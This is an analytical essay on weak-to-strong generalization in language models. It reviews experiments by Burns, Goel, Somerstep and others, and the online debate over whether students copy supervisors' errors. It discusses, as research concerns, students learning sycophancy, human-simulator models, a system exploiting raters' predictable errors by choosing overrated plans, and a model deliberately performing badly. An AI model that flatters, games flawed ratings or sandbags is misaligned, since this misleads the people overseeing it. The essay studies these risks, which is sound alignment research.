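A developer can calculate the first average without an answer key. The second requires only enough correct answers to estimate a single number. In the two worlds, q is v and the first average is 1. The second is 1 in world 1 and −1 in world 2, which gives gains of 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3. Here one correct answer would be enough, because it has the same sign as v in world 1 and the opposite sign in world 2.

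Real labels are noisy, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many correct labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to get the sign of the gain right 90% of the time when all the supervisors raised the same question. With independent questions, getting every sign right took 175 correct labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256 supervisors.

These labels must come from the task itself and from the full range of situations where the student will be used. If the dropped part matters in only one case in a thousand, a random sample of 100 correct answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. A developer could then get a reassuring estimate of the average gain but learn nothing about the rare cases, which may matter most for safety.

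### Any target the student can represent

The mathematics is the same whether the target is good or bad. Suppose someone trains a strong model to flatter users, using a weak model's labels for which of two replies is more flattering. If the strong model represents flattery well and cannot easily reproduce the weak model's mistakes, it will become better at flattery than its supervisor. The projection formula would give the same gain as for a model learning to judge whether answers are true.

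A gain therefore shows that the student learned something closer to the target than its labels were. Because this is true whatever the target was, a gain is not in itself evidence of good values. Skeptics also had reason to expect a positive PGR.

However, defenders of the benign reading can point out that much of what they want to show is already an assumption of these theorems. The student improves reliably only if it represents the target well, and Charikar and colleagues suggest that abundant pretraining data may give a model such a representation. If pretraining gives models good representations of honesty and of what people want, and poorer ones of their supervisors' mistakes, then the theorems explain why rough supervision would be enough to teach them both. The skeptic's point about flattery doesn't refute this, because a model could represent both honesty and flattery well and learn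 whichever one its trainers were aiming for.

The benign reading therefore depends on what models represent. The evidence that the student has a better representation than its supervisor is strongest in subjects such as school science, where there are correct answers to check the student's answers against. It is less clear that the student's representation of human values is better. If people understand what they want better than the model does, the experiment with swapped roles suggests that the student would tend to do worse by departing from their labels.

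### From linear models to language models

Most of these results describe a linear model trained on fixed features, while developers usually fine-tune a language model by adjusting weights throughout the network. The main argument for applying the results anyway is that fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. When the changes are small, the output shifts roughly in proportion to them, so fine-tuning behaves approximately like training a linear model whose features are the output's sensitivities to each weight. Dong and colleagues rely on this approximation and cite earlier research that supports it.

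The approximation gets worse if fine-tuning builds new features, because the set of answers the student can reach then changes during training. A large network may also be able to memorize its training labels, in which case the errors it keeps depend on details such as how long it trains. The theory also fits the confidence loss poorly, because that loss mixes the student's own rounded answers into the labels. The linear results are therefore a better guide to plain fine-tuning than to the confidence loss, which produced the largest gains on OpenAI's language tasks.

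There is some evidence that the misfit result holds even without its convexity assumption. Charikar and colleagues broke the assumption by adding a nonlinear step after the final layer, and the gain still closely matched the misfit for all three kinds of step they tried. But they used small networks and synthetic data, and all of Li and Cai's experiments are also synthetic.

Squared error also differs from accuracy. If a student raises its probability for a correct answer from 60% to 90%, its squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.01, but its yes-or-no answer stays the same. A large gain in these theorems might therefore mean little or no gain in the accuracy that most weak-to-strong experiments report.

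The projection account does not predict how PGR should change as students grow. A larger student may represent the target better, which reduces A, but it may also represent more of the supervisor's errors, which reduces the outside part. The account is therefore compatible with both the rising PGR on language questions and the falling PGR on chess. Experiments that directly control the supervisor's errors could show which effect is responsible for each trend.

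## The task-salience explanation

A strong student may do better than its supervisor because it had already learned the task in pretraining, and the weak labels only had to indicate which familiar task the trainers wanted. For example, a large language model was probably trained on many science questions along with their correct answers. Once the labels show that the task is to mark answers right or wrong, the model can use what it learned, even if many of the labels are wrong.

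Labels don't have to be very accurate to do this. Suppose a student can learn to answer "yes" either to correct statements or to incorrect ones, and its supervisor is right 60% of the time. With 100 labels, there is about a 97% chance that more of them will fit the first rule than the second. Yao and colleagues' mathematical model includes a step like this. Pretraining gives the student an axis that separates two kinds of case but doesn't determine which end represents which kind, so the student picks the orientation that fits the weak labels better.

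The labels must pull the student toward the supervisor's mistakes as well as identify the task. If they only identified the task, the student should get close to its ceiling as soon as the labels were good enough to do that. But with plain fine-tuning, PGR is usually well below 1, and on language questions and chess it rises with supervisor quality.

EleutherAI describes this balance in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough rules than for the correct answers, but the student's prior favors the correct answers. Suppose the prior odds favor the intended rule over imitating the supervisor by 1,000 to 1, and each label shifts the odds toward imitation by 1%. After 500 labels, the odds still favor the intended rule by about 7 to 1. After 700, they slightly favor imitation.

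### Having a concept and preferring it

The explanation requires the student to prefer the right concept as well as have it. A model has a concept if a simple classifier trained on correct answers could read it from the model's internal activity. It prefers a concept if it learns that one when its training would also allow others. A model pretrained on human writing may well represent both whether a claim is true and whether most people believe it. If the labels fit both equally well, what the model learns will depend on which it prefers.

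Most of the evidence is about whether the pretrained model has the concept. Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of a simple classifier on a pretraining snapshot predicted the student's later performance better than how well the snapshot predicted text. So how easily the particular concept can be read out seems to matter more than how good the model is in general. But a classifier trained on correct labels can't show which concept the model would have learned from weak labels.

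### Prompts, extra text and probes

Burns and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on salience. The first used seven language tasks to compare fine-tuning on correct labels with prompting, where the prompt contained either no solved examples or five. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest models, where five-example prompts rivaled fine-tuning on many tasks. Hase and colleagues' result with ten third-grade questions is similar. A short prompt is enough to bring out much of what models this large know about these tasks.

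This fits the salience explanation well, since the largest students also had the highest PGRs on language questions. However, prompting with five weakly labeled examples worked less well than prompting with five correctly labeled ones, so label errors hurt even a very capable model. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat plain fine-tuning on them, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either.

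The second experiment tried to make a task more salient. Before training students on the ChatGPT comparisons, Burns and colleagues trained them on the dialogues and replies as ordinary text, without showing which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also used the ground-truth labels to choose the best point to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, similar to the results on other tasks.

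This comes closest of the three to a causal test, because the experimenters changed the student's familiarity with the material and kept the weak labels the same. But the extra text may also have taught the student something. The ceiling model improved too, and some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text contained examples of good answers. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

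In the third experiment, they compared linear probes with fine-tuning and averaged the results over several language tasks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The 10-point difference between the first and last rows means that a probe on the base model's final layer misses some of what the model can use. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of that difference, so training on partly wrong answers made the right answers easier to find inside the model.

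The probe in the middle row was also clearly more accurate than the answers of students given plain weak-to-strong training. Those students contained information about the right answers that they didn't fully use in their own answers, so a good internal representation doesn't guarantee good behavior. Burns and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. A developer would still need a source of correct answers to train the final probe.

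### Weak labels compared with no labels

If the student already knew the task, the weak labels may not have helped it, and PGR doesn't measure whether they did. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the strong model scores 55% before any training, the student scores 50% after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5, which looks like a success, but training on the weak labels lowered the strong model's score by 5 points.

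The chess students that got worse with fine-tuning are a real case of this. Any advantage they had over their much weaker supervisors came from pretraining, and training on those supervisors' labels removed some of it.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization occurs only if the student outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision. By this standard, plain fine-tuning failed when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on three weaker models' solutions to grade-school and competition math problems. The model often became much worse at math.

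Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, got a better result with smaller, open models. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and averaged the results over 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
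| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling | 86.3% |

Here the student outperformed both its supervisor and the untrained model. PGR calculated from these averages is about 46%, and the student closed about 66% of the gap between the untrained model and the ceiling. So weak labels can be useful even by the stricter standard, although Goel and colleagues got this result with the confidence loss, not plain fine-tuning.

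The difference between the two papers' results probably has a lot to do with how much ability was left to elicit. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions, so training on weak solutions could elicit little more and could easily make the model worse. The model also had to write whole solutions, which gave it more opportunities to copy mistakes than a yes-or-no label does. The model without weak supervision is a fair baseline when it already does the task on request. When it doesn't, some supervision is necessary, and even poor labels may help.

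### Using labels only to identify the concept

Somerstep and colleagues also model the salience explanation mathematically. They treat a pretrained language model as a mixture of concepts, such as the personas it could adopt, each with its own way of answering. The strong model answers well but lacks information about which concept the trainers want. The weak supervisor uses that concept, although its answers are bad.

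Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward the supervisor's answers while it stays partly anchored to its original mixture. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the pull toward the supervisor. If the supervisor's answers are systematically off, then

student's error ≥ w² × (supervisor's bias)² + (1 − w)² × (untrained model's bias)²

with a further term that can only make the error larger. If the squared biases are 16 for the supervisor and 36 for the untrained model, the best possible value of w is about 0.69, and the student's error is still at least 11. No setting of w brings it to zero, even though the right concept was in the model from the start. In the terms of the projection account, this student can represent all of its supervisor's error, so it has no error it is forced to drop.

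Their alternative uses the weak labels only to identify the concept. They put some of the supervisor's answers in the strong model's prompt, have the model answer new questions the same way, and then fine-tune it on its own answers. Under their assumptions, the error from picking the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets more examples, though more slowly with a weaker supervisor. The main assumptions are that the model already has the desired concept and that it treats the examples as independent.

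They tested this by teaching models to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. GPT-4o then graded the trained models from 1 to 10 on content and style. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini on a set of questions that test truthfulness, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor:

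| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answers to prompts with weak examples | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's usual answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Bootstrapping passed on the style and many of the supervisor's mistakes. The last method, a stand-in for the confidence loss, protected the content but mostly lost the style. Only the first method did well on both style and content. The refined labels helped less in math, where they improved GPT-3.5 Turbo but gave GPT-4o-mini only limited gains.

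These experiments support the idea that a model's performance can come mostly from knowledge it already has. They also suggest that plain fine-tuning uses this knowledge poorly, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about default generalization. However, a pirate persona is easy to identify because every pirate answer displays it. A few examples may distinguish true answers from merely convincing ones much less clearly.

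### What labels can add to pretraining

A student may also have only part of the concept. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a small network in which each task depends on one direction in a space of d dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the search to s dimensions, but the student still has to find the direction within them. They prove that it can find the direction by training on the outputs of a sufficiently good weak model. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^1.5 and hardly depends on d. In a simulation with s = 128 and d = 1,024, the units that learned successfully reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect.

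This falls between elicitation and teaching, because the labels give the student something it lacked, but pretraining makes it much easier to learn. Awano and Suzuki similarly interpret the extra training on ChatGPT dialogues as concentrating the student on the relevant smaller space, though they warn that it could also distort what the student knows about other tasks.

Awano and Suzuki's proof doesn't explain a positive PGR, though, because the supervisor's error limits how closely the student can match the right direction. They count the student as stronger because it learns the task while keeping its other abilities, which the specialized supervisor never had. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, can overwrite related abilities. But in that comparison the training inputs come from the whole space rather than mainly from the relevant part, so the advantage of weak-to-strong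 training comes partly from better-chosen inputs.

Goel and colleagues argue that supervisors contribute knowledge of their own. Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions wrong, so a weaker model may get some questions right that a stronger one gets wrong. They measured how much each student's mistakes overlapped with its supervisor's, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Students gained more on tasks where the overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85 between overlap and gain. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

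Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that only the supervisor or only the ceiling model answered correctly. The student got 71.9% of the questions right when only the ceiling model was right, which they attribute to elicitation, and 42.2% when only the supervisor was right, which they attribute to knowledge the student picked up from the supervisor. A student that could combine everything the two models got right would score 89.2%, about 3 points above the usual ceiling.

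The 42.2% is harder to interpret than they suggest. These were yes-or-no questions, so a student that guessed would get about half right. To know how much the supervisor contributed, we would have to know how often a second copy of the strong model, trained separately on correct labels, gets the same questions right. The correlation could also arise because a student that differs more from its supervisor is less able to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

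Still, the salience explanation can't be complete, because trainers sometimes want things that no amount of pretraining would reveal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests such a case, using a method in which a model labels a dataset without outside help by searching for labels that make sense together. The dataset contained pairs of poems ranked by the taste of an imagined person who loves poems about the sun, so the better poem was always the one that mentioned it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, told only to judge which poem was better, did no better than chance. The model surely had the concept of the sun, but nothing indicated that the sun was the criterion, as even a few rough labels might have.

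### Pretraining leakage and the AlexNet test

Pretraining leakage may have made the language tasks unusually salient. If the pretraining data included similar questions and answers, for example from online forums, the model was already trained to produce the correct answers, so they are close to what it would output anyway. There might be no such text for an ability that a model acquires through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues also suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, since prompting should work best on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

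To test whether weak labels could work without leakage, they ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, the older image classifier that Liu and Alahi also used. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without seeing any category labels. The experimenters froze each DINO model, trained a linear classifier on its internal activations using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested the classifier on another 10,000.

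| Student | Supervisor | Student trained on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This kind of leakage can't explain these gains, because the students' earlier training included no examples of image classification, and they couldn't have been prompted to do it. Without labels they had no way to name a category, so the comparison with an untrained student also strongly favors the weak labels.

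But the test removes leakage without removing salience. Photographs of the same kind of object tend to look alike, so a model that learns which images are similar will partly sort them into the right categories on its own. Weak labels then only have to name groups that already exist. Concepts that matter for safety may not form such groups. For instance, an honest report and a skillful lie can look almost identical, even though they relate to the facts differently.

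The better student also recovered a smaller share of a larger gap and finished 10.7 points below its ceiling. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there were only two students and they differed in design and length of training. The experiment shows that weak-to-strong gains don't require demonstrations of the task in pretraining. But an experiment on image categories can't test whether the gains persist when the concept itself is unfamiliar.

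### Beyond human performance

The usual form of the explanation only accounts for performance up to about human level. If weak labels work by steering the student toward the closest behavior it saw in pretraining, that behavior will usually be a competent person doing the task. This can take a student well past a poor supervisor, but it gives no reason to expect the student to surpass the best people. Surpassing them would require another explanation, such as the way transformers (the type of network behind most language models) generalize from any data. That tendency is useful, since these models give good answers to questions nobody has asked before. But it comes from the design of the network rather than from human examples, so there is less reason to expect it to match what people intend.

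But superhuman skill doesn't always involve an unfamiliar concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses the example of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which pretrained models are already far better than people. The models could learn this without superhuman demonstrations, because clues about an author help predict the text. People can also easily specify the concept of a male author, because it is an ordinary one. Elicitation looks most promising in cases like this, where the concept is familiar and only the skill is unusual.

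The outcome is much less clear when the concept itself must be extended to new kinds of cases. People know what they mean by a safe building or a safe medicine, but a very capable system might propose something so unlike either that human writing doesn't determine what "safe" would mean for it. Different ways of extending the concept could then give different answers, even though all of them fit the weak labels on familiar cases.

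### Whether salience is a rival explanation

Defenders of the benign reading can accept most of this, since they expect pretraining to make the intended concept salient. People write about honesty, kindness and doing what someone asked at least as much as about school science. If familiarity makes a concept easy to elicit, these concepts should be easy to elicit too.

This reply is fair, and it means that salience doesn't refute the benign reading. But a gain on science questions is evidence that the answers to science questions are salient, so defenders of the benign reading still need separate evidence about honesty. The result on the most relevant task in the original experiments is discouraging. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap on the ChatGPT comparisons by default, even though people constantly discuss which answers are helpful. A defender could respond that the raters' choices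 were a narrow target, and that the improvement from extra text shows how quickly salience can be raised. That would be a reason for optimism about what trainers can do, but not about how models generalize when trainers don't intervene.

The intended concept must also be more salient than its competitors. A student model could represent the truth very well and still learn to give answers that people approve of, or that merely sound plausible, if either of those concepts were more salient.

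### When approval is more salient than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests what happens when another feature is more salient to the model than the truth. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. The researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most of the methods they tested. Most methods lost less than 5 points when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and less than 2 when they changed its tense. They infer that someone's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, and so interferes more with finding the truth.

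Another experiment used public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method tracked it. When the prompt asked about accuracy, all but one type of method still tracked political leaning more closely. The exception combined the predictions of many unsupervised probes. An 8-billion-parameter model may know too little about some of these statements to check them, which would leave it with little to use except their politics. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the result of the math experiment, because the same model did better on the same problems when no character expressed an opinion.

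These methods used either no labels or labels for a much easier task, choosing the larger of two numbers. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training. Its labels could point to the truth more directly, provided they were more closely related to truth than to approval. With human supervisors, this condition may fail in the very cases that matter. Suppose a person labels 1,000 answers by how convincing they are, and 900 of those labels also match the truth. A student that learns "convincing" will match all 1,000 labels, 100 more than a student that learns "true".

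If truth is more salient to the student, its head start may outweigh those 100 labels, as in EleutherAI's Bayesian picture. If convincingness is more salient, the head start and the labels both favor the wrong rule. Methods that rely more on the student's own tendencies, such as the confidence loss, would then make things worse. EleutherAI notes that a student retrained many times on its own answers might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the original task.

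## The error-imitation explanation

On the salience explanation, students do well because the right answers are easy for them to learn. The difficulty of learning their supervisors' wrong answers may matter just as much. Students trained on weak labels already copy some of their supervisors' errors, and they may outperform those supervisors only because they can't copy more. If so, the gain will last only while the errors stay hard to copy. A student that could predict its supervisor perfectly would gain nothing, and would be a human simulator like the one Christiano and colleagues warned about in their diamond example.

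### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues point out that plain fine-tuning trains the student to match its supervisor, so with unlimited data the student should imitate it perfectly and have a PGR of 0. Their students saw limited data only a few times, so how much they copied their supervisors depended partly on when training stopped.

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorized training examples, which tends to take several passes over the data. A student with a weak supervisor can overfit during the first pass without memorizing anything, because each new example gives it more evidence about how the supervisor goes wrong.

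This happened on the ChatGPT comparisons. When the student was only slightly ahead of its supervisor, its accuracy typically rose throughout training. When it was far ahead, its accuracy often rose at first, then started falling well before the end of the first pass through the data. To measure the loss, Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to pick the best moment to stop. Stopping there raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the comparisons and 15 on the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

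Without an answer key, a developer could stop training when the student no longer gets better at predicting weak labels it hasn't trained on, as EleutherAI did in its replication. On OpenAI's language tasks, stopping this way captured only about 5 of the 15 points. A student that is learning its supervisor's errors keeps getting better at predicting weak labels, so the check doesn't detect the problem.

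The fall in accuracy is some of the clearest evidence that students copy their supervisors' errors. If a question is too hard for a student, the student should get it wrong from the start. These students began to miss questions they had previously got right. Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, but when Burns and colleagues tracked agreement between student and supervisor during training, they often saw the student generalize well at first and then learn the supervisor's errors.

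### Agreement with the supervisor

A student that always gave the right answer would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on exactly 60% of questions. Any agreement above that must come from questions both models get wrong. With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement was high on all three kinds of task and for students of every size, and they take this as a sign that students imitate some of the supervisor's errors.

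The confidence loss reduced agreement between students and their supervisors, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor, even though it had trained only on the supervisor's labels.

More surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them and nobody had stopped their training early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is fairly little fine-tuning data. They point to similar findings in distillation, where a model trained to reproduce another's predictions often does so poorly, even with plenty of capacity.

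Defenders of the benign reading can find this trend encouraging, since copying might fade by itself as models improve. But the error-imitation explanation also predicts the trend if a small language model's errors become harder to copy as the student grows. Experimenters have to change the errors to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Equally accurate supervisors with different errors

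Burns and colleagues first did this in a simplified setting where they controlled exactly what the student could copy. They recorded the internal activity of a mid-sized model as it read science questions, then trained linear classifiers on those recordings. The student could use all of the recorded features and its supervisor only some, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

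| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own mistakes, which the student could copy exactly | Little or no improvement, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random mistakes at the same rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's own mistakes plus random ones | About as accurate as the supervisor was before the random mistakes |

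The last row shows how a student can have a good PGR without correcting any systematic error. Suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time and the experimenters flip a fifth of its labels at random, lowering their accuracy to 65%. If the student gets back to 75% and the ceiling is 85%, its PGR relative to the labels it received is 0.5. But it has only averaged out the added noise and is no more accurate than the original supervisor. The same split between errors inside and outside the student's reach appears in the linear theory.

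In the next experiment, Burns and colleagues took the correct labels for the ordinary language datasets and flipped just enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random questions, the longest or shortest questions, those the ceiling model was least sure about, or those it was most confidently right about. The labels were equally accurate in every version, but the students' results varied enormously.

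Errors on the longest questions were easy to fit, and students overfitted to them much faster than to a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Real weak models' errors seem to fall between these two cases, with enough pattern for students to learn some of them, but not right away.

In the most extreme version, the experimenters added a sentence to the end of every question in which a speaker gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked, "What do you think?" The student could then copy the supervisor's labels just by agreeing with the speaker.

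| Training method | Usual PGR | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The gain disappeared with plain fine-tuning. The average gain with the confidence loss is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although students trained with this loss made real gains on several tasks.

With the illustrative probabilities used earlier for this kind of test, a student's failure to recover half the gap would lower someone's confidence in the benign reading from 50% to about 31%. That is probably too big a change for this experiment. A one-step rule fitted all of the student's labels, while the intended rule was much harder and fitted only some of them, so almost any learner would have learned the one-step rule. The result rules out a very strong tendency toward the intended rule, but a student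 with a moderate tendency would also have failed this test.

On the other hand, the setup is less artificial than it looks, because the students in effect learned sycophancy. People often reveal what they think when they talk to a chat assistant, so if raters prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant has an equally simple rule to learn.

### The dispute over predictable human errors

Some of the sharpest disagreement about these results took place in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue between two invented characters, the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia points out that a neural network can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct digit remains slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings should then lead to catastrophe rather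 than slightly worse performance.

A commenter answered with lethality 20, the twentieth item on Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings will include those errors, so a system that learns faithfully from the ratings will learn the errors too. A powerful system that tries to maximize its ratings will seek out the cases where people judge wrongly.

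Turner replied that the weak-to-strong results count against this, because stronger students kept improving with labels from the same weak supervisor. Turner later clarified that the claim was only that lethality 20 isn't an obvious lethality, and said that labeling mistakes can and will make some things go meaningfully wrong. Stronger students did keep improving on the language tasks, but this was less true of chess, where accuracy flattened out as the gap between student and supervisor grew.

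The digit experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. If twenty noisy labels fall evenly across the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the one clean label brings the correct digit to three. A student that learns the most common label will be right every time. Another commenter pointed out that when the experimenters made one wrong digit as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. The human errors that matter for lethality 20 are those where the most common answer is wrong, and the digit experiments did not test that case.

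Turner objected that when a large minority of labels are wrong in a consistent way, that error can also be described compactly, yet it had done little damage. This is a fair point about errors that most raters avoid, but it gives little reassurance when most raters make the same error.

Yudkowsky's argument also has two parts. The weak-to-strong experiments test whether a student learns its supervisor's errors, but not what happens when a system searches for outputs that exploit those errors. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train an assistant against them, and they list the effect of doing so as an open question.

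Accuracy is a poor guide to this second part. Suppose a reward model has learned to overrate one plan in a hundred, because people would overrate those plans too. That barely affects its accuracy on randomly chosen plans. But if an AI generates 500 plans and picks the one with the highest rating, there is a 99% chance that at least one is overrated, and the AI may well pick it. A student could therefore drop most of its supervisor's errors and still keep enough to cause trouble.

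Another commenter cited a 2015 essay by Christiano, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, which compares two systems for labeling videos. The first predicts what label a person would choose, and the second works more directly from what the labels mean. If a video merely displayed an offer of $100 for calling it an apple, the first system might label it an apple, but the second would not. Christiano suggested that a search for simple programs would tend to find the first system, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the second. This is probably because a short program can run a very long computation, such as a simulation of a person, but a small circuit cannot. Training a neural network isn't quite either kind of search, so it is hard to tell by argument alone which system it will produce.

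### How many errors are copies?

One commenter used the charts in the OpenAI paper to try to estimate how much the student copied its supervisor. On the language tasks, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with it about 90% of the time when it was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong, although the 70% figure varied a lot with the student's size.

Since these are yes-or-no questions, a student that agrees with a wrong answer is also wrong. The student's errors out of 100 questions are therefore:

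- where the supervisor is right: 60 × 10% = 6
- where the supervisor is wrong: 40 × 70% = 28

The student gets 34 of 100 questions wrong. The commenter attributed all 28 shared errors to copying and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

This assumes that without weak labels the student would have answered all 28 questions correctly. As another commenter replied, some questions are hard for both models, and models with similar training can have similar quirks. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, they make nearly the same predictions, and a student of that size would have made most of those errors even if trained on correct labels. We can't say the student copied an error without knowing how the ceiling model does on the same questions, and the agreement charts don't show that.

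Suppose, as an illustration, that the ceiling model also misses 40% of the 40 questions the supervisor gets wrong. Then 16 of the 28 errors come from shared difficulty and 12 are copies. The table shows how this split changes as the 40% figure varies. It also assumes that the ceiling model makes the same 6 errors as the student where the supervisor is right.

| Ceiling's error rate where the supervisor is wrong | Shared errors | Copied errors | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
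|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 20 | 86% | 23% |
| 40% | 16 | 12 | 78% | 33% |
| 60% | 24 | 4 | 70% | 60% |

How much copying matters depends on whether we compare the student with a perfect score or with its ceiling. In the middle row, copying explains 12 of the student's 34 errors, or about a third, but it explains the whole 12-point difference between the student and its ceiling. The original estimate overstated how many errors were copies, but copying could still be the main way weak labels lower the student's performance.

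The same correction applies to the encouraging finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors. A larger model would make fewer of those errors even if it had trained on correct labels, so a larger student could repeat fewer errors while copying more. For example, a small student might repeat 80% of its supervisor's errors when a ceiling model of its size would make 75% of them anyway, so only 5% of the supervisor's errors are copied. A large student might repeat 60% when its ceiling model would make 30%, so the remaining 30% are copied, six times the small student's share.

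These numbers are invented, but they would fit the training curves, where accuracy fell mainly for students much stronger than their supervisors. Agreement on the supervisor's errors does not by itself show whether larger students copy less. Researchers would have to compare each student with its own ceiling model, question by question.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

According to a further comment in the same discussion, which took a middle position, developers can probably keep a stronger student from ever doing worse than a weaker one on most ordinary tasks if they stop training at the right time. They could estimate when to stop from trends across model sizes and from similar tasks that have good labels. This also assumes that the feedback judges how the model does its work as well as the outcome, and that the model isn't deliberately performing badly.

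The drawback of early stopping is that performance would probably level off. If stronger students pick up errors sooner, developers have to stop training sooner, and the student has less time to learn the task from the labels. Early stopping becomes more useful with scale if larger models speed up more at learning the task than at learning the errors. In the opposite case it becomes less useful, and performance could even fall.

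The same commenter was more worried about feedback on outcomes, where scores might not level off in this way. A model could keep scoring higher and seem to be improving while occasionally doing something terrible that happens to score well, and this would barely show in its average accuracy.

Early stopping seems a reasonable precaution, but the OpenAI results show that it is hard to time. Using weak labels to decide when to stop missed about two-thirds of the benefit on the language tasks. Similar tasks with good labels should be a better guide if the student learns errors at a similar rate on them. Early stopping also counts as steering, because a model that has to stop training at a carefully chosen moment to avoid copying its supervisor isn't avoiding copying by default.

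### Imitation in the limit

The argument that students will eventually imitate their supervisors seems simple. A strong enough student can represent anything its supervisor can, including the supervisor's own way of answering, and nothing predicts the supervisor's labels better. So given enough labels, the student should learn to imitate its supervisor exactly.

But this skips a step, because a student can have every hypothesis its supervisor has without having the same mixture of them. Suppose a supervisor splits its probability between two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If the supervisor generates each training example separately, the training data will be an irregular mix of heads and tails. The student may have both hypotheses but none on which the coin is fair. It then can't imitate the data, even though it is in one sense the more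 capable model.

The same could be true of behavior. If a supervisor gives good answers 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, a student that can represent only "answer well" and "answer badly" will learn to answer well, because that fits more of the examples. To imitate the supervisor, it would need a third hypothesis that mixes the two in the right proportions. Similarly, a program that faithfully imitates an old game console needs a much more powerful machine than the console itself.

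This helps explain why strong students don't simply copy their supervisors. It applies best when the supervisor writes text with some randomness. It applies less well to yes-or-no labels, where a model gives the same label every time it sees the same question, so the student only needs to represent one fixed pattern of answers rather than a mixture.

The gap in the argument also closes as the student gets stronger. A student much more capable than its supervisor is more likely to have the missing hypothesis, and with enough labels it will settle on that hypothesis. It is unclear how much more capable the student has to be, but schoolchildren often learn to say what the teacher wants to hear without being much cleverer than the teacher.

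One way to avoid this would be to limit the total influence of the weak labels. If each new label counted for less than the one before, and the weights added up to a finite amount, even an unlimited number of labels could not force the student to imitate. Early stopping does the same thing more crudely. With either method, the developers would have to decide in advance how much their own labels should count.

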